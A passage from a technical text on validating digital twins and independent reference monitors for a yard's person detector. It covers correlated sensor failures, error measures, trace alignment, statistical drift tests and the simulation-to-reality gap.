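Castelino and colleagues present this as a concept, which they plan to test first in a driving simulator with deliberately introduced faults. They list several open problems. A monitor that runs outside the vehicle doesn't use the vehicle's computing power, but it has access to less of the vehicle's internal data and may respond too late. The messages carry confidence values for an object's existence, class and measurements, which help only if each sender calculates them properly. Messages also arrive at different rates and with different delays,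 so the program may raise a false alarm because it fails to match two detections of the same person.

The model's estimate includes the report of the vehicle under test, which pulls the estimate towards that vehicle's errors. This hardly matters with twenty participants, but it might with three. The program could avoid the problem by leaving out each vehicle's report when checking that vehicle.

The number of reports also matters less than how different their origins are. Castelino and colleagues rely on vehicles having different designs. In the yard, ten identical tugs with the same detector might all miss a person lying on the ground, and a majority vote would then confirm the error. It would be worse still if the tugs passed on the list they had received from the mast camera, because the operator's eleven matching lists would then all come from one observation.

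### A twin filled from the vehicle's own detections

*CD-TWINSAFE* is an extreme case of this problem. Khaled, Khaled and colleagues (2026) mounted stereo cameras on a car and used a detector to find other cars and pedestrians. The car estimates each object's distance and speed and how soon a collision might happen, then sends the results over a mobile network to a 3D replica of the scene. The replica adds a figure when an object with a new identifier arrives and removes it when the car stops reporting that object. A remote operator can watch the replica and send warnings, and the driver's screen shows whether the situation is safe, hazardous or dangerous.

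Khaled and colleagues designed this to show a remote operator what the car has detected, and it is useful for that. It fits the broad definition of a digital twin, and even the strict one if the warnings return automatically. But it would be worthless as a reference for the car's detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the twin has no pedestrian either, so the two still agree. The same applies to anything outside the detector's two classes, such as a loose pallet. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that low light, glare and deep shadow can cause missed objects, and that the camera measures depth reliably only to about 15 metres, and the twin inherits all of these limits.

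This kind of twin can reveal only errors that occur after detection, such as lost messages or a mistake in converting coordinates. The operator can check a proposed reference for the same weakness by tracing each entry back to the instrument that produced it. If every entry came from the detector under test, the reference adds no evidence about the yard.

### How shared misses weaken the check

Most references fall between a copy and a fully independent observer. Suppose the yard's detector misses 5% of people and the reference misses 2%. If these misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, and the reference exposes 98% of the detector's misses.

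Now suppose that fog or glare blinds both the detector and the reference 1% of the time, while their overall miss rates stay at 5% and 2%. Out of 10,000 people, 100 appear while both are blind, so both miss all 100. Of the other 9,900, the detector misses 400 and the reference misses 100. If those misses are independent, both miss 9,900 × (400 / 9,900) × (100 / 9,900), or about 4 people.

| Out of 10,000 people | Independent misses | Both blind 1% of the time |
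|---|---|---|
| detector misses | 500 | 500 |
| reference misses | 200 | 200 |
| both miss | 10 | 104 |
| detector's misses that the reference exposes | 490 (98%) | 396 (79%) |

The joint miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.04%, although neither device performs worse on its own. Testing the detector and the reference separately would not reveal the increase. The shared misses also cluster in time. In a yard that works around the clock, both lists would show an empty lane for about 14 minutes a day, no matter how many people crossed it.

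Even a reference that never missed anyone outside the blind periods would expose only 80% of the detector's misses, instead of 79%. Halving the time both are blind would raise the figure to about 89%, with the overall miss rates unchanged. So once a common cause dominates, money is better spent on removing it than on making the reference more accurate.

Researchers usually express such dependence as a correlation ρ, which is 0 when misses are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If *p* and *q* are the two miss rates, the chance that both miss is

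*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

In the example with fog, ρ is about 0.31. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured this correlation for pairs of small neural networks that classify images. When both networks had the same training data, it was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for small photographs of animals and machines. Giving the networks different architectures barely changed it. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Average accuracy also fell, from about 91% to 90% on the letters and from 72% to 66% on the photographs, even though every network in the comparison trained on only half of the data.

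The largest improvement came from showing each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, which gave an average correlation of about 0.25. The team also tried to train networks not to fail together. When they pushed this hard, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters dropped from 91% to about 72%.

With the yard's miss rates, the reference would expose about 83% of the detector's misses if the correlation were 0.25. At 0.6 it would expose about 61%, and the detector would also have missed nearly everyone the reference missed. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments used toy images and tested classification instead of detection. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that two networks fail independently just because different teams built them.

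The operator also cannot easily prove independence by testing. For systems that must be extremely reliable, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. A test at the yard could reveal a strong correlation because miss rates there are much higher. But rare shared causes might never occur during the test, so the operator has to look for them by other means.

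### Removing shared causes

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults in cameras, lidar and radar by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. The operator can start looking for shared errors by asking, for each origin, what the detector and the reference have in common.

Using a different type of sensor for the reference mainly helps against errors caused by hardware or the environment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of radar, which works well in bad weather but can be misled by metal objects that have little effect on a camera. Fog may cause a camera to miss an object, while lidar may report one that isn't there because of reflections in the air. If fog makes the detector miss people and the reference report nonexistent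 objects, the two disagree, and the operator at least learns that something is wrong. The paper's safety argument assumes that errors from different sensors are approximately independent, which is more plausible for radar and a camera than for two cameras.

In the Cologne estimate, adding radar to cameras raised the cost by about a quarter, while adding lidar more than doubled it. Radar may therefore be the cheaper way to keep the reference from failing in the same weather as the system, although it is hard to use in a yard full of metal containers.

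Different sensors also need separate processing. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) points out that vehicles usually combine camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel. Overlapping views then provide redundancy but not independence. If the yard's operator feeds a radar's data into the detector to improve its list, that radar can no longer independently check the list.

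Sensor position matters because one obstacle can hide a person from every sensor on the same mast. Placing sensors apart can also reveal errors in the assumptions they share. Suppose two cameras, each 6 metres up, calculate positions as if the ground were flat, and a person stands on a loading ramp 1 metre high, 20 metres from the first camera. A line from that camera through the person's feet reaches ground level 24 metres away, so the person appears 4 metres too far away. If the second camera is on the same mast, it makes the same error and both calculate the same position. If it is on a mast 20 metres beyond the person, its error is in the opposite direction, and the two calculated positions differ by 8 metres.

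Training the two networks on separate data makes it less likely that neither has encountered, say, a person carrying a ladder. Choosing different suppliers may also help, and may guard against shared software faults, but two suppliers can train on the same public images or start from the same ready-made network, so the operator should ask about both before buying. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that the data matter more than the network's design.

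For the yard, the choices compare roughly as follows. The detector under test uses a camera on the west mast.

| Possible cause of a miss or wrong position | Second camera, west mast | Camera from another supplier, east mast | Radar, east mast | Radio tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low sun in the lens | shared | rarely shared | not shared | not shared |
| dense fog | shared | shared | mostly not shared | not shared |
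| container in the way | shared | rarely shared | rarely shared | mostly not shared |
| posture missing from the training images | shared if the network is the same | possibly shared | mostly not shared | not shared |
| wrong survey point or clock | shared | shared if both use it | shared if both use it | shared if both use it |

Tags do best in most rows, but they miss every visitor who has none. Combining tags with an east-facing or west-facing radar would cover more cases than either alone, provided the monitor keeps their reports separate. The errors in the last row are the hardest to avoid, because a program can compare the devices' outputs only if every device uses a common map and a common clock. If a surveyor has placed the map's origin half a metre too far north, all the devices can report matching positions that are half a metre wrong.

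## Checking the reference against the real site

Comparing the yard's devices with one another will never reveal an error in the map they all share. To find such an error, someone has to measure the yard with an instrument that does not depend on the map and compare the result with the reference.

The operator has to check the reference against the real site before relying on it and regularly afterwards, because masts tilt, tags fail and people move fences. The later checks are rare. *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Lucio, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 70 applications of simulation-based twins, only one of which included any periodic evaluation after the twin went into use.

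### Simple measures of error

For the first check, a worker could walk through the yard with a satellite receiver accurate to a few centimetres while the twin records where it places that worker. Where nobody can carry a receiver, aerial photographs can supply the true positions, as they did for Providentia. Either way, the operator ends up with pairs of values: the twin's value *P* and the measured value *D*. Mertens and Denil use four common ways of summarizing the differences:

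- The *root mean square error*, √(Σ(*P* − *D*)² / *N*) for *N* pairs, is in the original unit, here metres, and gives large errors extra weight. It cannot distinguish a steady error from an occasional large one. Five errors of 0.41 metres give the same result as four of 0.1 metres and one of 0.9.
- The *normalized distance*, |*P* − *D*| / σ, divides each error by the standard deviation σ of the twin's own predictions over repeated simulations. It becomes huge where σ is close to zero, for example at the start of a simulation, when every run begins from the same point. A vague twin can also score well, since an error of 1 metre counts as 5 if σ is 0.2 metres but only as 0.5 if σ is 2 metres.
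- The *mean relative error* averages |*D* − *P*| / |*P*|. It breaks down when the prediction is near zero. A predicted speed of 0.01 m/s and a measured one of 0.05 m/s differ by 400%, although both describe someone who is practically standing still.
- The *maximum relative error* is the largest of these ratios. It has the same weakness, and a single faulty reading can determine it.

All four need a pair of values, so the operator must count people who are missing from the twin separately.

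Fixed marks can provide a continuous check between surveys. If the operator paints a few marks on the ground and surveys them once, a program can compare their known positions every minute with the positions measured by a mast camera. The tilted mast described earlier would make the distant marks appear to shift. However, this checks only the camera's geometry, so it would not reveal that the twin had stopped recording people.

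### Detecting and correcting errors in a crane's twin

Mertens and Denil tested these measures on a laboratory model of a gantry crane, about a tenth the size of the cranes that unload container ships. Its twin is a set of equations for the motion of the cart and the swinging container. Before each move, the controller uses the equations to calculate the best path. The crane then follows this path, and a program compares its position, speed and rope angle with the simulated values, so every ordinary move also tests the twin.

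They set the alarm threshold for each measure at the highest value from ten normal moves. This is simple but makes false alarms fairly likely. If normal moves are interchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten on any given measure. Lucio and colleagues found that thresholds in this field are often ad hoc, and that none of the studies they reviewed explicitly reported a false-alarm rate.

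In the first test, which was entirely simulated, Mertens and Denil set the rope length wrong by up to 10% in either direction, and all the measures rose with the size of the error. For the real crane, they wanted to imitate worn roller bearings, which slow the cart down. Tightening the cart's screws had this effect but was hard to undo exactly, so they left the crane unchanged and raised the model's maximum speed from the normal 0.281 m/s by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20%, with ten moves at each setting. The table gives the smallest error that each measure detected.

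| Measure | Position | Speed | Rope angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| root mean square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| normalized distance, mean | 10% | 10% | unreliable below 20% |
| normalized distance, root mean square | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |
| mean relative error | 2% | 5% | unreliable |
| maximum relative error | unreliable | large errors only | large errors only |

So measures that had all worked in simulation performed very differently on the real machine. Mertens and Denil suspect this is partly because a higher maximum speed also changes the path the controller calculates, and each path may need its own threshold. The yard's operator could run a similar test by shifting the twin's map by 0.2 metres and seeing which measures raise an alarm.

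Mertens and Denil then corrected the twin by having a program search for the maximum speed that minimized the squared differences between the simulated and measured positions and speeds. The crane's true maximum averaged 0.282 m/s. When the search started from the planned maximum, its estimates averaged 0.294 m/s, about 4% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.024. When it started from 90% of the planned maximum, they averaged 0.279 m/s, about 1% too low, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimate therefore depended on the starting value, and Mertens and Denil admit that they could simply have looked up the highest measured speed in the log.

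Re-estimation works only while the equations still describe the system. If the yard's twin assumes flat ground and a builder adds a ramp, adjusting the camera angle won't correct all the positions, and the twin needs a new ground model. The operator must also re-estimate from independent measurements, because fitting the twin to the detector's list would remove the differences the twin is meant to reveal.

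Updating a model can introduce new errors, so *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends two checks, one during operation to decide whether the model needs updating and another after an update, before the model supports decisions again. It also warns that the old threshold may not suit the updated model.

### Aligning traces that are out of step

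The measures above compare values from the same moment. If the twin runs a second late, it gets every position of a walking person wrong, even if it reproduces their route perfectly. Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin*, deal with this by matching up similar states before measuring how far apart they are:

1. Record the real system and the twin as *traces*. A trace is a series of *snapshots* taken at a fixed interval, each containing only the properties that matter.
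2. Choose a *maximum acceptable distance* for each property, usually two to three times the accuracy of the measuring instrument.
3. Give every possible pair of snapshots a similarity score *S*. For a number, this is 1 minus the difference divided by the maximum acceptable distance, or 0 if the difference exceeds that distance. With several properties, *S* is the average, but one property beyond its limit makes the whole score 0.
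4. Find the alignment with the highest total score. Each snapshot may pair with at most one snapshot from the other trace, the pairs must stay in order, and any snapshot without a partner is a *gap*.
5. Calculate the percentage of matched snapshots and the distances between them.

The fourth step uses the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which dates from 1970 and originally compared proteins. It builds up the best alignment from shorter ones. If *H*[*i*, *j*] is the best score for the first *i* snapshots of one trace and the first *j* of the other, then

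*H*[*i*, *j*] = max { *H*[*i*−1, *j*−1] + *S*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*), *H*[*i*−1, *j*] − *g*, *H*[*i*, *j*−1] − *g* }.

The first option pairs the two latest snapshots. The other two leave one of them without a partner, at a penalty of *g*.

Suppose a worker walks down the yard's lane with a receiver that gives positions of 0.0, 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 metres at one-second intervals. The twin gives 0.0, 0.1, 1.5 and 3.2 metres. The maximum acceptable distance is 0.4 metres and the penalty is 0.2. The table has the receiver's positions on the left and the twin's along the top, and all scores start from 0 at its edge.

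| | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | **1.0** | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | **1.8** | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | **2.3** |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **2.1** |

For example, the score in the cell where both positions are 1.5 is the largest of 0.8 + 1, 0.6 − 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.2, which is 1.8. The best total score is in the bottom right corner. Tracing back from there through the options that produced each score gives the path in bold, which pairs 0.0 with 0.0, 1.5 with 1.5, and 3.0 with 3.2. The twin's 0.1 and the receiver's 4.5 are unpaired.

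Three of the four snapshots match, with a largest difference of 0.2 metres and an average of 0.07 metres. Without alignment, the root mean square error would be 1.21 metres. The operator learns that the twin follows almost the right route but runs a second late.

The delay still matters because the worker covers 1.5 metres in that second, and a tug needs their current position. For much the same reason, Mertens and Denil avoid methods that correct for time shifts. In the yard, alignment helps explain why two traces differ, but the comparison without alignment shows whether the twin is good enough. Muñoz and colleagues also allow the time of each snapshot to be treated as another property with its own limit, though they did not do this in their examples.

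#### Grouping gaps and masking idle periods

The basic algorithm tends to scatter single gaps among the matches, which makes a delay hard to recognize. Muñoz and colleagues therefore charge a penalty *o* for opening a gap and a smaller penalty *e* for each snapshot in it. The algorithm then has to keep track of whether a gap is already open. If *X*[*i*, *j*] is the best score for an alignment that ends with *xᵢ* in a gap, then

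*X*[*i*, *j*] = max { *H*[*i*−1, *j*] − *o* − *e*, *X*[*i*−1, *j*] − *e* },

and a matching formula covers gaps in the other trace. *H* is then the best of these two scores and the score for pairing the snapshots. With the recommended penalties of 1 and 0.1, one gap of five snapshots costs 1.5, whereas five separate gaps cost 5.5.

Idle periods cause a different problem. Muñoz and colleagues studied an elevator whose speed changed only about 10% of the time. With a maximum acceptable distance of 0.15 m/s², pairing accelerations of 0 and 0.005 m/s² while the elevator is idle or moving steadily scores 0.97, but pairing 0.70 with 0.76 m/s² as it speeds up scores only 0.6. The algorithm therefore favored matches in the idle and steady periods and left two of the four real accelerations unmatched. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the scores of snapshots from those periods by 0.005 and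 exclude them from the distance calculations. An empty lane in the yard would have the same effect, because a poor twin could score well overall by matching the real site through a night when nobody was there.

#### Results for four machines

The percentage matched is the number of matched snapshots divided by the length of the longer trace. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the twin is not faithful if this percentage is below about 90%, and that above 95% the alignment is good and fidelity should be judged by the distances. They leave the final thresholds to the user. The percentage has to be checked first because the distances are calculated only from matched snapshots. When they added false accelerations to the elevator's trace, the percentage fell from 94% to 75%, but the largest and average distances stayed the same.

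| System | Snapshots matched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| elevator, commercial simulator | 94% | largest difference 0.12 m/s²; the simulator lacks a small smoothing movement at each stop |
| elevator, simplified model | 83% | not faithful |
| incubator heated for 3 s at a time | simple model 86–89%, detailed model 89–92% | neither model is good enough |
| incubator heated for 30 s at a time | simple model 72–77%, detailed model 97–98% | the detailed model is off by about 0.1°C on average |
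| robotic arm, slow movements | 91–92% | adequate |
| robotic arm, picking up and dropping an object | 78–79% | the arm reacts too slowly |
| toy car | 70% | collisions and late turns do not match |

The incubator's detailed model was doubtful for short bursts of heating but very good for long ones, which shows why a twin needs a stated validity domain. For the arm, the model was the reference and the robot was tested against it. The toy car's "real" trace was synthetic, so this example shows how the method handles yes-or-no properties such as a collision, but not how well a twin matched an actual car.

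The method compares complete recordings, and doubling their length makes the calculation take about four times as long. For use during operation, *Towards Measuring Digital Twins Fidelity at Runtime* (Muñoz, Troya and Vallecillo, 2024) aligns only a window of the most recent snapshots. When an elevator ran two seconds behind its twin, a two-second window was too short to contain the same movement in both traces, so the percentage of matched snapshots dropped sharply at every acceleration. With a ten-second window, it never fell below 77%, and the gaps in the alignment revealed the delay. But a longer window also hides brief errors. If a person vanishes from the yard's twin for 2 seconds in a 60-second window, about 97% of the snapshots can still match. That would be a good result for an elevator, but in the yard the error could be fatal.

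### When both the twin and the site vary by chance

Some twins predict a range of outcomes. For example, the yard's twin might simulate how long a tug will take to cross the main lane, which depends on who walks past. One slow crossing doesn't show that the twin is wrong, because some crossings would be slow even if the twin were perfect. Averaging the errors doesn't help much either, because the range of crossing times is different on a quiet night than on a busy morning.

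*Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins* (Rhodes-Leader and Nelson, 2023) solves this by converting every outcome to the same scale. For each crossing, the twin runs thousands of simulations of the same situation, and the operator records what fraction of them took no longer than the real crossing. If the tug took 48 seconds and 7,000 of 10,000 simulated crossings took 48 seconds or less, the value is 0.7. If the twin is right, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely in any situation, so the operator can pool values from nights and mornings. Too many values near 1 mean crossings take longer than the twin predicts. Too many near both 0 and 1 mean crossing times vary more than it predicts, and too many in the middle mean they vary less.

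A statistical test then checks whether the values are spread too unevenly to be due to chance. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson compared three tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest departure from an even spread, the Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to departures at both ends, and a control chart raises an alarm if any single value is too extreme. Anderson-Darling performed best overall, although it needed 10,000 simulations per decision to keep the false alarm rate near the intended 5%. The table shows how often it raised an alarm in artificial experiments.

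| Error in the twin | 10 decisions | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (false alarms) | 5% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| average wrong by about a tenth of the typical spread | 12% | 20% | 37% | 63% |
| real variance 1.91 times the twin's | 26% | 43% | 66% | 91% |
| real variance 0.54 times the twin's | 1% | 4% | 16% | 57% |

The control chart was often the quickest to detect extra variation, but it almost never noticed when reality varied less than the twin.

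Their more realistic example is a simulated city with ten fire stations. After a major incident, a twin recommends which fire engines to move so that as many calls as possible get a response within 15 minutes. The twin does not account for altered traffic signals in one area, which delay some journeys by up to 4 minutes. In 92 of 100 repetitions, both the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and the Anderson-Darling test detected the problem within 40 decisions.

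With three shifts a day and one independent result per shift, the yard's operator would need about two weeks to collect 40 results. The test therefore suits slow, systematic errors, such as outdated crossing times, and can't protect anyone from a sudden failure. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson also found that detection is much slower if the twin starts out right and drifts later, because the early good results dilute the bad ones, so they suggest testing only a fixed number of recent decisions. The method also assumes that the results are independent, which would not hold if one traffic jam delayed several tugs.

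### Messages that arrive late or out of order

An accurate reading can be out of date by the time the twin uses it. Suppose a worker's tag reports a position beside the lane and, a second later, a position in the lane. If the first message arrives last, a carelessly written twin will show the worker back beside the lane. Ordinary testing may never produce this order of messages.

In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues check such cases by *model checking*, in which a program works through every state that a simplified description of the system can reach. Their example is a drone whose twin uses sensor messages to estimate the condition of the drone's structure, then orders a cautious or an aggressive manoeuvre. They restrict every quantity to a few whole numbers and describe each radio channel as a queue that can deliver messages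 out of order, within a limit on the delay. The program then tries every possible order of sending, receiving, calculating and flying.

One of Huang and colleagues' rules was that each command the drone carries out must have a later timestamp than the one before. The program found a sequence that broke this rule. The drone performed a default manoeuvre because it had received no command yet, then received and carried out a command with the same timestamp as the default. The description of the receiving step did not compare timestamps, so an old command could also have replaced a newer one. They corrected the description so that the drone accepts only commands newer than the last one it received.

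The number of states limits how much detail such a check can include. The basic version, with two sensors, had 12.6 million states and took 15 hours on a 64-core computer. Adding a third sensor raised this to 13.5 million states and 48 hours. But splitting one of the drone's steps into two reduced the count to 1.2 million and the time to 2 hours, so how engineers describe a system can matter more than its size.

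The guarantee covers only the simplified description. Huang and colleagues assume that the sensors work and that the prediction model is correct, and engineers still have to show that the real software matches the description. The goal is also weak for a safety monitor, because the twin's state only has to come close enough to the real one at some point. A twin of the yard has to stay close to the real state, within a stated delay. It should discard any tag reading older than the last one from the same tag. If a tag has sent nothing for longer than the permitted delay, the twin should mark that worker's position as unknown instead of showing the old one.

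### Conditions that do not occur in normal operation

Continuous checks use whatever data the site produces. Mertens and Denil point out that these checks therefore cover only the conditions in which the system operates, and that engineers can't repeat a measurement until the system happens to do the same thing again. Their crane's twin is valid in a laboratory without wind. If a gust moved the container outdoors, the program might detect the movement but could not identify the gust as the cause.

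In the yard, a winter of checks might include 50,000 people walking upright and nobody lying on the ground. However well those records match, they provide almost no evidence about whether the twin would record someone who has collapsed. The operator should list the conditions in the intended validity domain, count how often each has occurred during a check, and stage the missing ones while the tugs are switched off. For example, a colleague with a receiver could lie down behind a pallet at night or in the rain.

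If the twin records the person in every one of 100 independent staged trials, its true miss rate under those conditions could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Dense fog can't be staged, so it has to stay outside the validity domain until it has occurred often enough for the operator to measure the twin's errors in it.

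## Testing the system in a simulated copy of its site

The yard's operator cannot produce fog on demand or risk a near-collision in the real yard, but can simulate both in a copy of it. A program renders what the mast camera would see, and the detector processes these images as if they were real. Because the program placed every object, it already has the ground truth, meaning the objects' true positions, to compare with the detector's list. Collecting ground truth in the real yard takes much more work.

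Testing in simulation is limited by the *simulation gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in a simulated copy of a place and in the place itself. A detector may find everyone in a simulated yard and still miss people in the real one. Measuring the gap requires repeating some of the simulated scenes at the real site.

### Building the copy and running the test

For the yard, the procedure has five steps:

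1. Reproduce the site. A survey or 3D scan supplies the ground, walls and racking. The operator adds whatever moves or changes, including pallets, trailers, and people in various postures and clothes.
2. Reproduce the camera, with its position, angle, lens, exposure and noise.
3. Generate scenes and run the detector on them, using the same software version and confidence threshold as in the yard.
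4. Compare each list with the true positions and record every missed person and phantom.
5. Choose some of the scenes at random, stage them in the real yard, and compare the detector's errors scene by scene.

Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2024) describe the fourth step for a driverless shuttle on a university campus in Tallinn in *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins*. Their software records success or failure for each object in each frame. It can report the results in 10-metre bands of distance from the vehicle, because errors close to the vehicle matter most. The yard's operator could group results by distance from the nearest tug in the same way.

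The second step needs its own check. NVIDIA photographed calibration charts with 12 car cameras, then rebuilt the charts and cameras in its simulator. Matching chart corners in the real and simulated images were 1.4 pixels apart on average with its most accurate rendering and 1.62 pixels apart with real-time rendering. Both figures are below the 2 pixels that the company accepts when it calibrates real cameras, but it notes that no standard defines an acceptable error for a simulated sensor. In the yard, shifting a 40-pixel-wide box sideways by 1.62 pixels would lower its IoU only from 1 to about 0.92, so an error of this size would rarely change whether a detection counts.

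A site's geometry is easier to reproduce than its colours or the faults of particular sensors. NVIDIA also compared colours, using a measure based on human vision, but left the effect of colour differences on neural networks for later tests. Generic sensor models leave out some sensors' faults. *VisionSIM* (2026) reproduces these faults for one commercial lidar, including glare and distortion when too many photons arrive at once. It reports that modelling these effects lowered the simulated lidar's error by about 1.53 metres.

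*Fidelity Requirements for Simulating Sensor Performance in Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a Mississippi State University study by Goodin, Carruth and colleagues (2023), treats the scene and the sensor as separate sources of error. It examines how the level of detail in each model relates to the quality of synthetic camera images. The distinction is useful when a test goes wrong, because either model could be at fault. If the operator models every pallet but gives the camera a perfect lens, the images will have no glare. If the lens is accurate but the simulated yard is nearly empty, the test will contain too few objects that the detector could mistake for people.

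A detector may respond differently to a simulated image than to a photograph, even if the simulated image is very realistic. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), which pairs real driving images with simulated ones, points out that the usual measures of image quality describe how similar two images look, not whether a perception model responds to them the same way.

The fifth step requires a real site where people can repeat the simulated scenes. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, released an open-source twin of its track in December 2024. McGuire (2026) recounts in *Mcity Profiles in Innovation* that Mcity added physics-based models of cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors in March 2025. By August 2025 the company Parallel Domain had built a second, more detailed replica from recordings of drives around the track. Teams can run a test in the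 replica and then repeat it on the track. McGuire, who is Mcity's managing director, gives no figures for how well the results agree, so the twin is useful for measuring the simulation gap but is not yet evidence that the gap is small.

### Why equal averages can mislead

Suppose the operator stages ten scenes, each with one person, in both the real and the simulated yard.

| Scene | Real yard | Simulated yard |
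|---|---|---|
| 1. walking at midday | found | found |
| 2. walking at dusk | found | found |
| 3. crouching behind a pallet | **missed** | found |
| 4. carrying a ladder | found | **missed** |
| 5. low sun in the lens | **missed** | found |
| 6. wet asphalt | found | found |
| 7. standing beside a forklift | found | found |
| 8. orange vest, orange container | found | **missed** |
| 9. far end of the lane | found | found |
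| 10. half hidden by a trailer | found | found |

The detector finds eight of the ten people in each yard, so recall is 0.80 in both, but the simulation predicted neither of the real misses. A report that gave only the averages would make the simulation look perfect. An engineer who relied on the simulation would collect more training images of ladders and orange vests, which the detector already handles, and would do nothing about crouching people or low sun.

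The results match in six of the ten scenes, fewer than the average of 6.8 that would match if the simulated misses had fallen on two scenes at random.

In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) turn this kind of comparison into a score. They pair each object in a real photograph with the same object in a synthetic image, run one detector on both, and measure the overlap between its best box and the true one as intersection over union (IoU). The score is the absolute difference in IoU within each pair, averaged over all pairs. If we count a found person as 1 and a missed one as 0, the table above gives a score of 0.4, even though the averages are equal.

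Chen and Negrut applied the method to rocks in photographs of an imitation lunar landscape and in two sets of rendered images, each made with a different model of how surfaces reflect light. For a detector trained on the photographs, the average IoU difference between photographs and rendered images was 0.23 for one rendering method and 0.32 for the other. The first was therefore more realistic, though a difference of 0.23 could still turn many detections into misses. When they trained the detector on rendered images instead, the two sets of rendered images were almost identical by this measure (0.03 to 0.05) and further from the photographs (0.38 and 0.46). Because the results depend on how the detector was trained, the operator should run the comparison with the detector that the yard uses.

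Pairing objects can be difficult. Shadows hid some rocks in the photographs but not in the renderings, and the camera positions differed slightly, so Chen and Negrut needed a program to align the two sets of rocks. In the yard, surveyed marks on the ground would make this easier. Where exact pairs don't exist, the earlier method in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) first measures what share of the images in each set have a counterpart with a similar context in the other. If few of the synthetic images have a counterpart, a good score on them is little evidence of how the system will perform at the real site.

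### Paired tests on real robots

Robot arms provide some of the best evidence on how well simulated results predict real ones, because researchers can put the same objects in the same places in simulation and in reality. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a digital twin of a low-cost arm and its table, then ran five control programs on 45 matched layouts. None of the programs had been trained on real data from that table. The tasks included placing one object between two others and putting objects in a bin.

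| Control program | Success in the twin | Success on the real arm | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| language-model agent using Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The twin ranked all five programs in the correct order, but it overstated how well each one performed, and the amounts varied too much for a single correction to fix the results. The twin's result, success or failure, matched the real arm's on 56% to 91% of individual layouts, depending on the program. In 57 of the 67 mismatches, the arm succeeded in the twin and failed in reality.

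Much of the gap on the bin tasks arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) notes that methods which build a twin from a short video scan leave physical properties such as weight at default values, or estimate them without checking them against measurements. A scan of the yard would have the same weakness, since it records a trailer's shape but not its weight.

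An operator choosing between two detectors may only need to know which is better, and Hickok's results support using a twin for that. But to decide whether either detector is good enough for a lane with people in it, the operator needs the actual miss rate.

#### Correcting the simulated results

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of paired trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate of real performance is

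(1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y* − *f*),

where *f* is the simulated result for a scene and *Y* the real one. The first term is the average over *N* scenes that the operator only simulates. The second is the average difference between reality and simulation over *n* scenes tested in both.

Suppose the detector finds the person in 95% of 2,000 simulated scenes. In 50 more scenes tested both ways, it finds the person 48 times in simulation and 44 times in the real yard, a drop of 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is therefore 95 − 8 = 87%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the operator draws the scenes at random from the conditions of interest.

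The benefit depends on how well the paired results match. Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects and calculated intervals from 60 paired trials at a time:

| Test | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| program trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| more general program, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| same program, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

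In the last case, the simulator could not predict the small variations that remained once the hardest position was gone. More generally, simulated trials help only if the differences *Y* − *f* vary less than the real results do. In the ten-scene table, the variance is 0.16 for the real results and 0.4 for the differences, so adding thousands of simulated scenes would make the estimate less certain than one based on the real trials alone.

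Savings of 20% to 25% are modest. A stronger reason for the yard to use simulation is that it can test scenes that are too dangerous to stage, but the yard can't correct those results with paired trials.

### The lidar twin in Hannover

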